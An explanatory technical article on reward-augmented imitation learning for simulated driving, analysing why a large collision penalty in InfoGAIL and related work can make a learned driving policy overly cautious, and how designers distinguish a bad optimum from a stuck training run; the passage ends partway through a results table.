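# When an added collision-avoidance reward makes an imitation learner too cautious

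## Imitation learning with an added reward, and a driving agent it made too cautious

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent to behave like a demonstrator, using recordings of the demonstrator's behaviour. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing it down. Driving is a standard example, since a person can supply hours of acceptable driving without being able to state a formula for it. But a competent driver rarely crashes, so the recordings contain little about crashes or the moments just before them. Designers often fill this gap with a hand-written reward for avoiding collisions, and they have to decide how much weight to give it relative to imitating the demonstrator. If the weight is too high, the agent stops resembling the demonstrator and does whatever avoids collisions most easily, which may be crawling, swerving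 or standing still.

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) trained a simulated car to imitate a person's driving from images of the road, using TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator). The paper is mostly about separating driving styles that are mixed together in one set of recordings, but Appendix D.3 describes an agent that became too cautious because of an "excessively high reward for avoiding collision". It was too "afraid" (the paper's own quotation marks) of "the previous car", presumably the one in front, and turned repeatedly so that friction would slow it down "dramatically". Li and colleagues call this behaviour clearly undesirable.

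The appendix entry on this failure in *InfoGAIL* (2017) is two sentences long and refers to a video. It gives no formula for the collision reward, and the paper doesn't state the reward's weight for any experiment. Nor does the paper report how many training runs ended this way, how far the car got, or what a smaller reward would have produced. The instructions that Li, Song and Ermon published with their code cover only the paper's two main driving tasks, and none of the three reviewers on its NIPS review page mentions the failure. So the claim that the size of the reward caused the behaviour rests on the researchers' word. Their account is some evidence, since they built the system and watched it train, and later driving experiments supply some of the missing numbers. But this case alone shows only that the failure can happen, not how often or at what reward weight.

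The policy controlled steering, acceleration and braking, so the agent could always brake, which is the ordinary way to keep clear of the car ahead. The paper does not explain why the agent swerved instead. Any explanation is conjecture, and stating one properly requires some technical concepts.

### Policies, rewards and copying

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. In the InfoGAIL driving experiments, the state was an image of 110 by 200 pixels and ten numbers: the car's velocity in three dimensions, its two preceding actions (three numbers each) and the damage it had taken. The action was three continuous numbers, for the steering, the accelerator and the brake.

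A *reward* is a number attached to a state, or to a state and an action, that measures how good it is. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise the total reward it collects over time,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody can compute this expectation exactly for a racing simulator, so the training program estimates it from *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the policy in the simulator, from a starting position until the run ends, and averaging over many of them gives the estimate.

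The method works well when the designer can write the reward, which is easy for chess or Go. Li and colleagues point out that a reward for driving would have to balance safety, comfort and efficiency, and it is hard to say in advance how many seconds of delay a slightly larger gap is worth. Imitation learning avoids this problem by training the agent to copy a human's driving.

The simplest version is *behaviour cloning*, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. It needs no simulator and trains quickly. But when the policy drives by itself, its errors compound. A small steering error puts the car slightly off the line the human took, in a situation the recordings cover less well, so the next error is more likely and perhaps larger.

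A policy that errs on one step in a thousand and, in the worst case, never recovers because nothing in its data shows how, will spend on average about 107 steps of a 500-step run lost. If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be half a step. The worst-case loss grows with the square of the run's length while the loss is still small. Li and colleagues show a milder form of this in a toy problem in which an agent moves around a plane at constant speed and the demonstrator traces rough circles. The cloned agent starts on the circles and drifts off.

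### Learning from a critic

*Adversarial imitation* answers the problem by letting the agent practise in the simulator during training. The best-known method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a *critic* (the literature also calls it a discriminator), which looks at a state and an action and estimates whether they came from the agent or from the demonstrator. The agent earns reward for being hard to tell apart. In symbols, with $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy and $D$ for the critic, the objective is

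$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; A(\pi, D) - \lambda H(\pi), \qquad\text{where}\quad A(\pi, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log(1 - D)].$$

The critic outputs a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for state-action pairs that look more like the agent's. The maximisation over $D$ trains the critic to give high outputs to the agent's pairs, which raises the first term of $A$, and low outputs to the demonstrator's, which raises the second. The minimisation over $\pi$ trains the policy to produce pairs that get low outputs from the critic. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness.

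For a fixed policy the best possible critic has a simple form. Write $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ for how often the agent visits a pair and $\rho_E(s,a)$ for how often the demonstrator does, with later visits discounted. Then

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)}.$$

If the agent does something twice as often as the demonstrator, the ideal critic outputs two thirds for that behaviour. If the two behave identically, it outputs one half everywhere, which gives the agent no signal to change. Apart from the entropy term, training the agent against this critic minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the two patterns of behaviour.

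At each step, the policy receives a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$, which is about 2.3 when the critic's output is 0.1, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 0.1 when it is 0.9. This reward is the *imitation signal*, the part of the training signal that comes from resembling the demonstrator. Unlike a hand-written reward, it depends on the current policy, because the critic retrains as the policy changes. A manoeuvre that earned a good score early in training may therefore earn a poor one later.

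The critic improves on behaviour cloning because it also scores the places the agent reaches by its own mistakes. When the car drifts towards the verge, the critic's output is high because the human was seldom there, and training pushes the policy to steer back. In the toy problem, GAIL produced circles but merged the three kinds in the demonstrations into a sort of average. InfoGAIL's contribution was to separate them.

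Li and colleagues changed the critic for their driving experiments. They used a variant from the literature on image generation, the Wasserstein objective, which drops the logarithms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[D(s,a)].$$

The critic now outputs an open-ended score, still lower for behaviour like the demonstrator's, and the training program clips every weight in the critic network to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to keep the scores from growing too large. The change was meant to address the original objective's tendency to give the policy vanishing gradients and to collapse several kinds of behaviour into one. The new scores have no natural unit, so even if Appendix D.3 had stated the weight on its collision reward, the number would mean little without the typical size of the critic's scores.

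The critic also judges only one state-action pair at a time, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In a task where human drivers overtook another car on either the left or the right, plain GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swing suddenly to the left, which may have earned it reward for imitating both. Most individual moments resembled something a human had done, but the critic could not penalise the unnatural manoeuvre as a whole because the objective has no term for whole manoeuvres.

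### Adding a reward by hand

Li and colleagues had two reasons for adding a reward of their own to the imitation signal. An imitator that succeeds perfectly is only as good as the person it copies, so a mediocre demonstrator puts a ceiling on the result. And although a complete reward for driving is very hard to write, particular constraints are fairly easy: do not hit other cars, do not leave the road. *Reward augmentation* is their name, taken over from earlier work, for putting such constraints into the objective as extra reward or penalty. With it, the full InfoGAIL objective (the paper's equation 4) becomes

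$$\min_{\theta,\psi} \max_{\omega}\; A(\pi_\theta, D_\omega) - \lambda_2 H(\pi_\theta) - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi_\theta, Q_\psi) - \lambda_0\, \eta(\pi_\theta).$$

The subscripts $\theta$, $\omega$ and $\psi$ are the adjustable weights of three networks: the policy, the critic and a helper network $Q$. The first term, $A$, is GAIL's imitation signal. The new element is $\eta(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}[r(s)]$, the average of a hand-written reward $r(s)$ over the states that the policy visits. The policy minimises the whole expression, so the minus sign in front of $\lambda_0\,\eta$ makes it seek more of this reward. When $r(s)$ concerns collisions, the term is a *collision penalty*, whether the designer subtracts reward for crashing or adds reward for not crashing. Its *penalty weight*, $\lambda_0$, sets how much it counts relative to imitation.

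The two remaining terms have little to do with collisions. $L_I$ serves the paper's main purpose. The policy receives a code at the start of each rollout (say, one value for passing on the left and another for passing on the right), and $L_I$ is high when the helper network can recover the code from the driving, which pushes the policy to give each code a distinct style. $H$ is the entropy again. In these experiments the policy's randomness had a fixed spread, so $H$ was constant and had no influence. Without these two terms, the objective is the sum of a critic trained on the data and a rule the designer wrote, with the rule multiplied by a weight the designer chose. If the rule pushes the policy toward driving that no human would do, only the critic's part counteracts it.

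Li and colleagues say reward augmentation gives the agent extra incentives "without interfering with the imitation learning process". This is true of the critic, whose update does not include $\eta$, so it keeps learning the difference between agent and human as before. But the policy's update combines the imitation term with the added reward, and where they conflict, the policy has to give up some of one for the other. In Appendix D.3, the added reward interfered with imitation by making the car too cautious.

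Imitation already discourages collisions. The critic's input includes the car's damage, so if the demonstrator rarely damaged the car, the critic can use damage to recognise the agent and penalise it, even without the added reward. A hand-written collision penalty adds to this effect, whose size is unknown, so it is unclear how much the penalty itself contributes.

### What the added rewards did elsewhere in the paper

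When it introduces equation 4, the paper reports that a penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road significantly improved the distance the car covered. But the experiments it then describes use two other rewards, neither of which explicitly penalizes collisions. The paper discusses the outcome of an explicit collision-avoidance reward only in the appendix, where it reports the failure.

The first of the two went into the main driving tasks. In *turn*, the human took a bend from the inside or the outside lane; in *pass*, the human overtook on the left or the right. Each task came with 80 demonstrations of 100 frames. Li and colleagues added a constant reward at every time step, to encourage the car to "stay alive" as long as possible. They note that this can serve as another way of reducing collisions and off-lane driving, because either one ends the episode. The equivalence is easy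 to check. If each step pays $c$, then a car that could otherwise drive on indefinitely gives up

$$c + c\gamma + c\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

at the moment it crashes. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ (values chosen for illustration, as the paper gives neither) a crash costs 100. So a modest payment for each step can hide a large collision penalty. It also pays a parked car exactly as much as a moving one.

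The reported results show none of the trouble this might suggest. The cars learned both manoeuvres, and in *pass* the distance they travelled, averaged over 60 rollouts, rose steadily during training. It is impossible to tell how much the constant reward contributed, because neither task has a comparison run without it. A reviewer on the NIPS page had complained that it was unclear whether these experiments used reward augmentation and, if so, how it was defined. The final version includes a one-sentence answer but no added comparison.

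Li and colleagues ran a proper comparison for the second reward, which encouraged the car to drive faster. In this longer test, the car shared the track with other cars, and the human had supplied 20 demonstrations of 500 frames each while trying to drive as fast as possible without a collision. Li and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time and measured the average rollout distance, which they define as the distance travelled before a collision, up to the maximum length of the simulation.

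| Driver | Average rollout distance |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 701.83 |
| GAIL, with none of the paper's improvements | 914.45 |
| Full method without the replay buffer (a store of earlier rollouts for reuse in training) | 1031.13 |
| Full method without the added reward | 1123.89 |
| Full method without the Wasserstein critic | 1177.72 |
| Full method | 1226.68 |
| Human | 1203.51 |

Adding the reward increased the car's distance by about 103 units, or 9%, roughly twice the gain from the Wasserstein critic and half the gain from the replay buffer. It took the car from 7% below the human to 2% above. The authors interpret this as the reward working as intended, by letting the agent outperform its demonstrator.

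The 9% looks like a real effect. The 2% is less certain, since the table has no error bars and the paper does not report how many rollouts each figure is based on. The measure also calls for caution, because once a car can avoid collisions until the simulation ends, it can increase its distance only by going faster. The added reward encouraged exactly that, so the reward and the test were nearly the same. Beating the human on this measure therefore means driving farther in the allotted time, and the paper does not measure whether the driving looked more or less human as a result.

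Appendix D.3 offers a useful contrast. In the long test, the reward and the demonstrations encouraged the same behaviour, because the human was already driving as fast as was safe. The added reward therefore pushed the policy further toward behaviour that the critic mostly scored well. The collision reward in the failure case encouraged something different. The authors write that the agent was meant to drive at around 80 km/h in all their experiments, so a car that slows down dramatically to stay away from traffic has departed from the demonstrated behaviour because of the hand-written term. Reward augmentation thus helped in one setting and failed in another, within the same paper and simulator. The two settings differ in the kind of reward and presumably in its weight, so they cannot show which difference mattered more, though the authors attribute the failure to the weight.

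### Why swerve, when the car had a brake?

The hand-written reward in equation 4 depends only on the state. If $r(s)$ measures something like closeness to the car ahead, a car that has dropped back by braking receives the same reward as one that has dropped back by losing speed in a series of turns. The collision reward therefore explains why the agent slowed down, but not how. The critic, the policy's starting point and the difficulty of learning to use a brake are possible explanations for how it did so, though what follows about all three is conjecture.

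The critic may have penalized braking more than turning. If the demonstrations behind the failed run resembled those of the long test (the appendix does not specify), they came from someone driving as fast as possible, so hard braking on an open stretch would have been rare and turning the wheel common. A critic that scores each moment separately could then score heavy braking worse than any single turn, and the agent would be penalized less for losing speed through a series of turns. Scoring moments separately is also the weakness that let plain GAIL combine two overtaking manoeuvres into one. However, the critic also receives the two preceding actions, so it could have detected rapid alternation between left and right.

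The starting point may also have mattered. Li and colleagues began training from a behaviour-cloned policy, limited the size of each update, and kept the amount of randomness in its actions fixed. A policy copied from a driver who seldom braked would rarely brake hard enough to learn that braking works.

Some independent evidence suggests that braking is hard to learn in this simulator. *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*, a blog post by yanpanlau (2016), describes training a TORCS car with a different algorithm and no demonstrations. The reward was for speed along the track, with deductions for sliding sideways and for straying from the centre. Learning to brake was much harder than learning to steer or accelerate. Braking lowers speed, and therefore the reward, at once, while the benefit comes later, at the bend. When the agent could brake freely during random exploration,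 it often braked so hard that the car stood still and the agent learned nothing further. yanpanlau avoided this by applying the brake on only 10% of exploration steps, after which the car accelerated on the straights and braked properly before turns.

The two cases are only loosely parallel. Slowing down reduced the agent's reward in the blog's setting but increased it in the failure case, so half of the blogger's explanation does not apply unless Li and colleagues also kept a reward for speed. The other half, that exploration works badly with a brake, might apply. A log of the critic's scores for braking and for turning would help greatly in deciding between these explanations, but the paper does not include one.

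## How a collision penalty comes to outweigh imitation

Once a designer adds a collision penalty, training minimises the sum of two costs:

$$J_r(\pi) = g(\pi) + r\,c(\pi).$$

The imitation gap $g(\pi)$ is the distance between the agent's pattern of behaviour and the demonstrator's, as measured by the best possible critic. The expected penalty $c(\pi)$ is the probability that a rollout enters a penalised state, such as a collision, multiplied by the penalty weight $r$ (the $\lambda_0$ of the InfoGAIL objective). *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) uses an objective of this kind in a method called Reward Augmented Imitation Learning (RAIL). RAIL's penalty term actually measures discounted time in penalised states, which is close to the probability of entering one if the first entry ends the run and the discounting is mild.

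If the demonstrator never enters a penalised state and the learner can copy the demonstrator exactly, the perfect copy has $g = 0$ and $c = 0$. Its total loss is therefore 0 for any $r$. Neither $g$ nor $c$ can be negative, and any policy that behaves differently has a positive gap $g$, so perfect imitation remains the best policy however large $r$ is.

The penalty can still help during training. *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a robotics paper, compares training with and without a penalty for forcing the fingertips into the piano. Both versions learned to play properly with the fingertips, but the one with the penalty improved much faster at first. Once the robot had learned the technique, it no longer triggered the penalty, so the term became constant and did not affect which behavior was best.

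### RAIL's theorem and the truncation effect

Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a convergence result for a stricter version of the problem. Let $U$ be the set of state-action pairs that the designer rules out, such as colliding, leaving the road or braking too hard. The theorem considers only policies that never enter $U$. It has three conditions:

- The critic and the policy can represent any function.
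- The critic reaches its optimum at every iteration.
- Every policy update improves the objective.

Under these conditions, alternating between critic and policy converges to the permitted behaviour closest to the demonstrations, which is the solution of

$$\min_{\rho_\pi}\; \int\!\!\int \big(\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)^2\, ds\, da \quad \text{with } \rho_\pi = 0 \text{ on } U,$$

where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are again the discounted frequencies with which agent and demonstrator visit each pair. (RAIL also makes all the simulated cars share one policy, which averages over different drivers. That constraint has nothing to do with collisions.) The proof uses convexity. If two patterns of behaviour both avoid $U$, so does any average of them, whatever the shape of $U$, and so the constraint does not disturb convergence. But this convexity belongs to the space of behaviour patterns, while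 training adjusts the weights of a neural network, where nothing comparable holds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede in a footnote that their conditions may not hold exactly in practice.

If the demonstrator avoids $U$, the theorem's limit is the demonstrator's own behaviour. If the demonstrator sometimes enters $U$, the constraint removes that part of the behaviour, and more training cannot recover it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this the *truncation effect*. The agent must spend the time that the demonstrator spent in $U$ elsewhere. If one ignores the car's dynamics, the squared distance above is smallest when that time is spread evenly over everything permitted, including things the demonstrator never does. The dynamics limit what a real car can do, so the replacement behaviour will be less arbitrary than that, but it still may not appear in the demonstrations.

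The theorem treats the penalty as a hard constraint, but the RAIL program used in training adds a finite penalty of $r$ for time spent in $U$, which the theorem does not cover. By the argument above, this difference is harmless if the demonstrator never enters $U$ and the learner imitates it perfectly. Otherwise, the policy can accept some collisions, with a penalty of $r$ for each, or imitate less closely to avoid them, depending on what the learner is capable of.

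### Three ways to drive behind another car

Suppose the learner can manage three behaviours behind a slower car. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | Imitation gap | Crash probability | Total cost | At $r=5$ | At $r=20$ | At $r=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following normally | 0.1 | 0.05 | $0.1 + 0.05r$ | 0.35 | 1.10 | 2.60 |
| Driving slowly | 0.6 | 0.01 | $0.6 + 0.01r$ | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
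| Stopping | 1.0 | 0 | $1.0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The demonstrator would score 0 in every column, but it is not in the table because the learner cannot copy it exactly. The learner's best attempt at normal following still crashes in one run out of twenty.

Following and slow driving cost the same when $0.1 + 0.05r = 0.6 + 0.01r$, which gives $r = 0.5/0.04 = 12.5$. Slow driving and stopping cost the same when $0.6 + 0.01r = 1.0$, which gives $r = 40$. So following is best below 12.5, slow driving is best from 12.5 to 40, and stopping is best above 40. (Following and stopping tie at $r = 18$, but slow driving is cheaper than both there. A learner that never discovered slow driving would go straight from following to stopping at that point.)

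The best policy changes abruptly at these values. Raising $r$ from 12.4 to 12.6, a change of under 2%, increases its gap from 0.1 to 0.6, while raising $r$ from 13 to 39 has no effect. A designer who tried weights of 1, 10 and 100 would see normal driving at 1 and 10 and a parked car at 100.

The same geometry appears whenever a designer adds up rewards with weights. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, each policy's score is then a straight line in the weights, and the best available score at any weight is the highest line. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best score is a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights, so its slope can change only at the corners. Some sensible compromises are therefore never the best choice at any weight. Suppose a fourth behaviour, easing off a little, has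 a gap of 0.35 and a crash probability of 0.035. At $r = 12.5$ its combined loss is 0.79, against 0.725 for both following and slow driving, and at every other weight at least one of those two is also better. A designer who prefers easing off cannot get it by tuning $r$. If it had a gap of 0.3 and a crash probability of 0.03, it would be best between $r = 10$ and $r = 15$.

The clean thresholds come from assuming a short list of behaviours with fixed scores, and it is less clear how sharp the jumps are in practice. With many intermediate behaviours available, the steps may be small enough to look gradual. The imitation gap is also not a fixed reward. A mixture of two behaviours can be closer to the demonstrator than the two are on average, which would make the transitions less abrupt.

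### What a large enough penalty guarantees

Above $r = 40$, penalising crashes gives the same solution as forbidding them. This is an instance of a general result about *exact penalties*. For a convex problem in which some option satisfies the constraint with room to spare, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that any penalty weight above a certain finite value gives exactly the constrained solution. That value is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which loosening the constraint would improve the objective.

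In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove something similar for control problems. They assume deterministic dynamics, a starting state from which the system can avoid failure forever, and a limit $T_f$ on how long after becoming unavoidable a failure can occur. Under these assumptions, any penalty above some finite size makes the best policy both safe and as good at the task as any safe policy can be. The formula for a sufficient penalty divides by $\gamma^{T_f}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so the penalty grows quickly when the agent discounts the future heavily. If $T_f$ is 100 steps, this division multiplies the penalty by about 2.7 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and by about 38,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

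Whether this result justifies a very high penalty depends on which safe policies are available. Massiani and colleagues optimise over all possible controllers, including one that drives well and never fails. In the three-policy example, the only policy that never crashes is stopping, so any weight above the threshold makes stopping the optimal policy. This satisfies the guarantee but is useless to a designer who wants the car to drive.

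Most designers would also accept a small collision risk to make progress. Massiani and colleagues show that a penalty alone is poorly suited to this problem. The best policy under a non-zero risk limit may have to choose randomly between a safer action and a riskier one, in fixed proportions. But the penalty weight that makes the two actions equally good also makes every mix of them equally good, from constant failure to complete caution.

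### Caution as the cheap way to avoid a crash

A policy can lower its crash probability by driving more skilfully or by driving less. Skilful driving requires judging another car's speed from images and braking by the right amount at the right time, while driving less takes almost no judgement, because a network can hold the brake down by producing the same output for every image. In the example, a more skilled follower with a gap of 0.1 and a crash probability of 0.01 would beat slow driving at every weight, and stopping at every weight below 90. The penalty rewards both skilled following and stopping, but stopping is far easier to learn.

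Slowing down has part of the same effect, since it gives a clumsy driver more time to correct mistakes. Swerving can take the car out of another car's path without having to estimate that car's speed. It also slows the car, which is how the car in Li and colleagues' failure case lost speed. Swerving has less evidence behind it than stopping, which occurs in quite different systems. In *IMAGINE* (2026), agents exploring simulated indoor spaces received a penalty of 3 for a collision, which also ended the run, and they learned to stay still. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a simulated car that receives a penalty of 100 per collision and has a minimum speed above zero, because "standing still is an excellent method for avoiding collisions".

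*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) trains its driver model on a hand-written reward before training it on human data. Without intervention, the model would learn in the first stage to brake to a standstill. To prevent this, the reward included a minimum required speed, low enough that the car could still avoid a collision by braking gently, at 1 m/s². The policy then had a reason to accelerate when the road was clear and was not penalized for slowing behind another car or at a stop line.

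A large collision penalty does not always make a driver too cautious. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without any human driving data. They gave each car random penalty coefficients between 0 and 1 for collisions and for hitting the road border. Cars with a low border coefficient left the road more often, but raising it above about 0.25 made no further difference. The tests used the highest coefficients from training, yet on the Waymax benchmark, which starts from recorded traffic, the two models made 162% and 207% of the human drivers' progress along the route. These models had trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving, with a reward that also encouraged reaching waypoints and keeping up speed. Skill and a reward for progress seem able to prevent excessive caution at penalty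 coefficients of this size, though the experiment did not separate their effects or test coefficients above 1.

### Penalised states that the demonstrator visits

Even a learner that copies perfectly can become too cautious if the demonstrator sometimes enters penalised states. Suppose the imitation gap is 0, but the demonstrator enters a penalised state in 5% of runs. Faithful driving then incurs an expected penalty of $0.05r$. The learner switches to slow driving at $r = 0.6/0.04 = 15$, up only from 12.5 with imperfect imitation, and to stopping at 40, as before.

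Bhattacharyya and colleagues write that demonstrations normally satisfy the constraint; for example, vehicles do not drive off the road. For actual crashes this is nearly right. Sisask and colleagues report that the recorded human drivers in the Waymax benchmark have an off-road rate of 0.32% and a collision rate of 0.61%, though some of those events may be errors in the recorded positions. Small rates still matter when the weight is large. If the demonstrator's collision rate is 0.61%, a policy that never collides but has a gap of 1.0 beats perfect imitation once $r$ exceeds 164.

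The claim is weaker for penalties that begin before a crash. One version of RAIL's penalty applies within half a metre of the road edge and when braking exceeds 2 m/s². In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), which combines imitation and reinforcement learning for driving, the default collision term penalises any distance under one metre to another vehicle, and the road-edge term works in much the same way. Human drivers pass parked cars on narrow streets with less room than that. An agent copying them is penalised for each pass, and if the weight is high enough, it will do something the humans did not, such as creeping, moving far out into the oncoming lane or waiting behind the parked car. This is a weaker form of the truncation effect, because a finite weight discourages the demonstrated behaviour without ruling it out.

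### Crashes at the start of training

The thresholds describe the best policy, but training starts with an untrained policy that crashes often. If that policy has an imitation gap of 0.9 and a crash probability of 0.8, and $r = 10$, a weight at which normal following is the best of the three behaviours, then its total loss is $0.9 + 8 = 8.9$, about 90% of which is the collision penalty. Reducing the crash probability by 0.1 lowers the loss by 1.0, which is more than the policy would gain by closing the entire imitation gap. Early updates therefore mostly reduce crashes, and the quickest way to do that is to drive less.

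Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, explain how a collision penalty can stop a car from driving toward its goal. Their agents learn by reinforcement alone, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. An agent acting at random is far more likely to hit something than to reach its goal. If a collision does not end the run, the penalties accumulate, and the agent's *value function*, its running estimate of future reward, can become too low. Most of the actions it tries, including acceleration, then count as worse than expected, and the update makes them less likely. The agent learns to stay on the road without heading for the goal. A collision penalty can therefore cause this problem even when it is smaller than the reward for success.

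Once a car has stopped, the collision penalty also makes it hard to start again. Stopping has a loss of 1.0. A clumsy first attempt to move off, with a gap of 0.8 and a crash probability of 0.3, has a loss of $0.8 + 3 = 3.8$ at $r = 10$. The update pushes the policy back towards stopping, even though competent following would have a loss of only 0.6. An attempt with the same gap would do better than stopping only if its crash probability were below 0.02, which is lower than the competent follower's.

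*OptLayer* (2017) found some evidence of this effect in a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle and its own base. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the robot never learned to avoid collisions. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less, but the penalty discouraged exploration. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, with half as many collisions at 200. The experiment tested only four penalties, so it shows the direction of the effect but not where a threshold lies.

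### Bad optimum or stuck run?

If the car ends training parked, the cause is either a *bad optimum* or a *stuck training run*. At $r = 50$ it is a bad optimum, because stopping has the lowest loss of the three behaviours and the optimiser has correctly found it. At $r = 10$ it is a stuck training run, because following has a loss of 0.6 and stopping has a loss of 1.0, so the optimiser has missed a better policy that was within reach.

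An overcautious car looks the same whether the objective itself favours too much caution or training has got stuck, but the fixes differ. If the objective is at fault, more exploration or longer training will not help, and a better optimiser will only reach the overcautious policy sooner. The designer has to change the objective (by lowering the collision weight, narrowing the set of penalised states or rewarding progress) or make the learner skilled enough to drive normally with little collision penalty. If training is stuck, the objective can stay the same, but the training has to change. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough exploration and enough positive signals early in training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) discusses runs caught in a "conservative local optimum of not moving" and suggests a better starting policy, or a collision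 weight that starts small and rises to its intended value as the driving improves.

The example shows why increasing the weight during training can work. At $r = 0.5$, the clumsy attempt to move off has a total loss of $0.8 + 0.15 = 0.95$, slightly less than stopping, so training keeps and refines it. By the time the weight reaches 10, the policy may already be following competently, with a loss of 0.6.

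*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the four-legged robot could learn to stand still, which satisfied several penalty terms at once, and neglect the reward for moving at the commanded speed. Multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training fixed this. The robot walked even though the final reward was the same as before, so standing still cannot have been the best policy under that reward, and the earlier training had got stuck on a worse one.

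*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same approach for collisions. It applies no penalty until the agent can follow a reference path, then increases the penalty gradually. The agent therefore has to keep updating its estimates of future reward as the penalty changes. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) also changes the final objective, ending with collision and off-road penalties above their starting values and no reward for progress, which fades to zero during training. A schedule like this may get a car past the early crashes, but it doesn't protect against a bad optimum at the end, because the rewards in the last stage of training determine which policy is best.

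To find out why a policy is too cautious, a designer can score it and a competent policy on the same training objective, at the final penalty weight. If the competent policy scores better, the training run got stuck; if the cautious one does, the objective is at fault. The competent policy has to be one the learner could produce, such as a behaviour-cloned driver. The demonstrator's own recordings are unsuitable because a demonstrator who never crashes has a loss of 0 at every weight, which would make every failure look like a stuck run. In adversarial imitation, the designer also has to train a fresh critic against each policy before comparing their imitation gaps, because a critic trained against a policy that stays parked has learned to recognise parked cars.

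A designer who mistakes a stuck run for a bad optimum will lower the final weight, and the car may then start moving under a reward that tolerates far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues found that such rewards are common in reinforcement learning for driving. Of the nine published reward functions that they could analyse this way, seven gave a higher score to a drive that crashed halfway than to never leaving the parking space. None required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of the nine was for a racing game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

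Li and colleagues' failure case looks more like a bad optimum than a stuck run. Their behaviour-cloned starting policy could already drive to some extent before the collision reward took effect, and training led it away from that. A stuck run remains possible, because a cloned policy also crashes and the penalty would have been large from the first update. Comparing the cloned and overcautious policies' scores on the same objective would show which explanation is right.

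## Deciding whether to add a collision penalty

The main reason to add a collision penalty is that demonstrations contain almost no collisions. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network to imitate some 26 million crash-free examples from about 60 days of continuous real-world driving. The network handled stop signs, red lights and lane following well. But on a narrow street with a parked car, it sometimes hit the car or got stuck behind it, although there was room to pass.

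Imitation losses typically measure how far the learner departs from the human's driving, so a 20-centimetre error can add the same loss on an empty road as beside a parked van. A collision penalty distinguishes these cases. But designers can also reduce crashes by changing the recordings, which doesn't reward the car for standing still, so a penalty is justified only if it helps more than better data would.

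### More data from hard situations

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper from Waymo, Google and Berkeley, tested both remedies on the same set of over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into 10-second segments. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would collide, or nearly collide, in a given segment, and used its scores to select the hardest 1% and the hardest 10%.

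They compared four drivers. One used behaviour cloning, and another used MGAIL, a version of adversarial imitation that exploits a differentiable simulator. A third, SAC (soft actor-critic), learned from a hand-written reward alone. The fourth, BC-SAC, combined cloning with that reward by maximising

$$V(\pi) + \lambda\, L(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect and $L(\pi)$ is the average log-probability that it gives to the human's recorded actions. The second term is behaviour cloning, so $\lambda$ here is the weight on imitation rather than on the penalty. In practice, the training program alternated between the two terms, with eight reinforcement updates for every cloning update. The reward consisted only of the one-metre distance penalties mentioned earlier, and it paid nothing for progress.

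The results below are averages over three training runs for drivers trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road. Route progress is the distance covered along the route, relative to the human driver's.

| Driver | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Route progress, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
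| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

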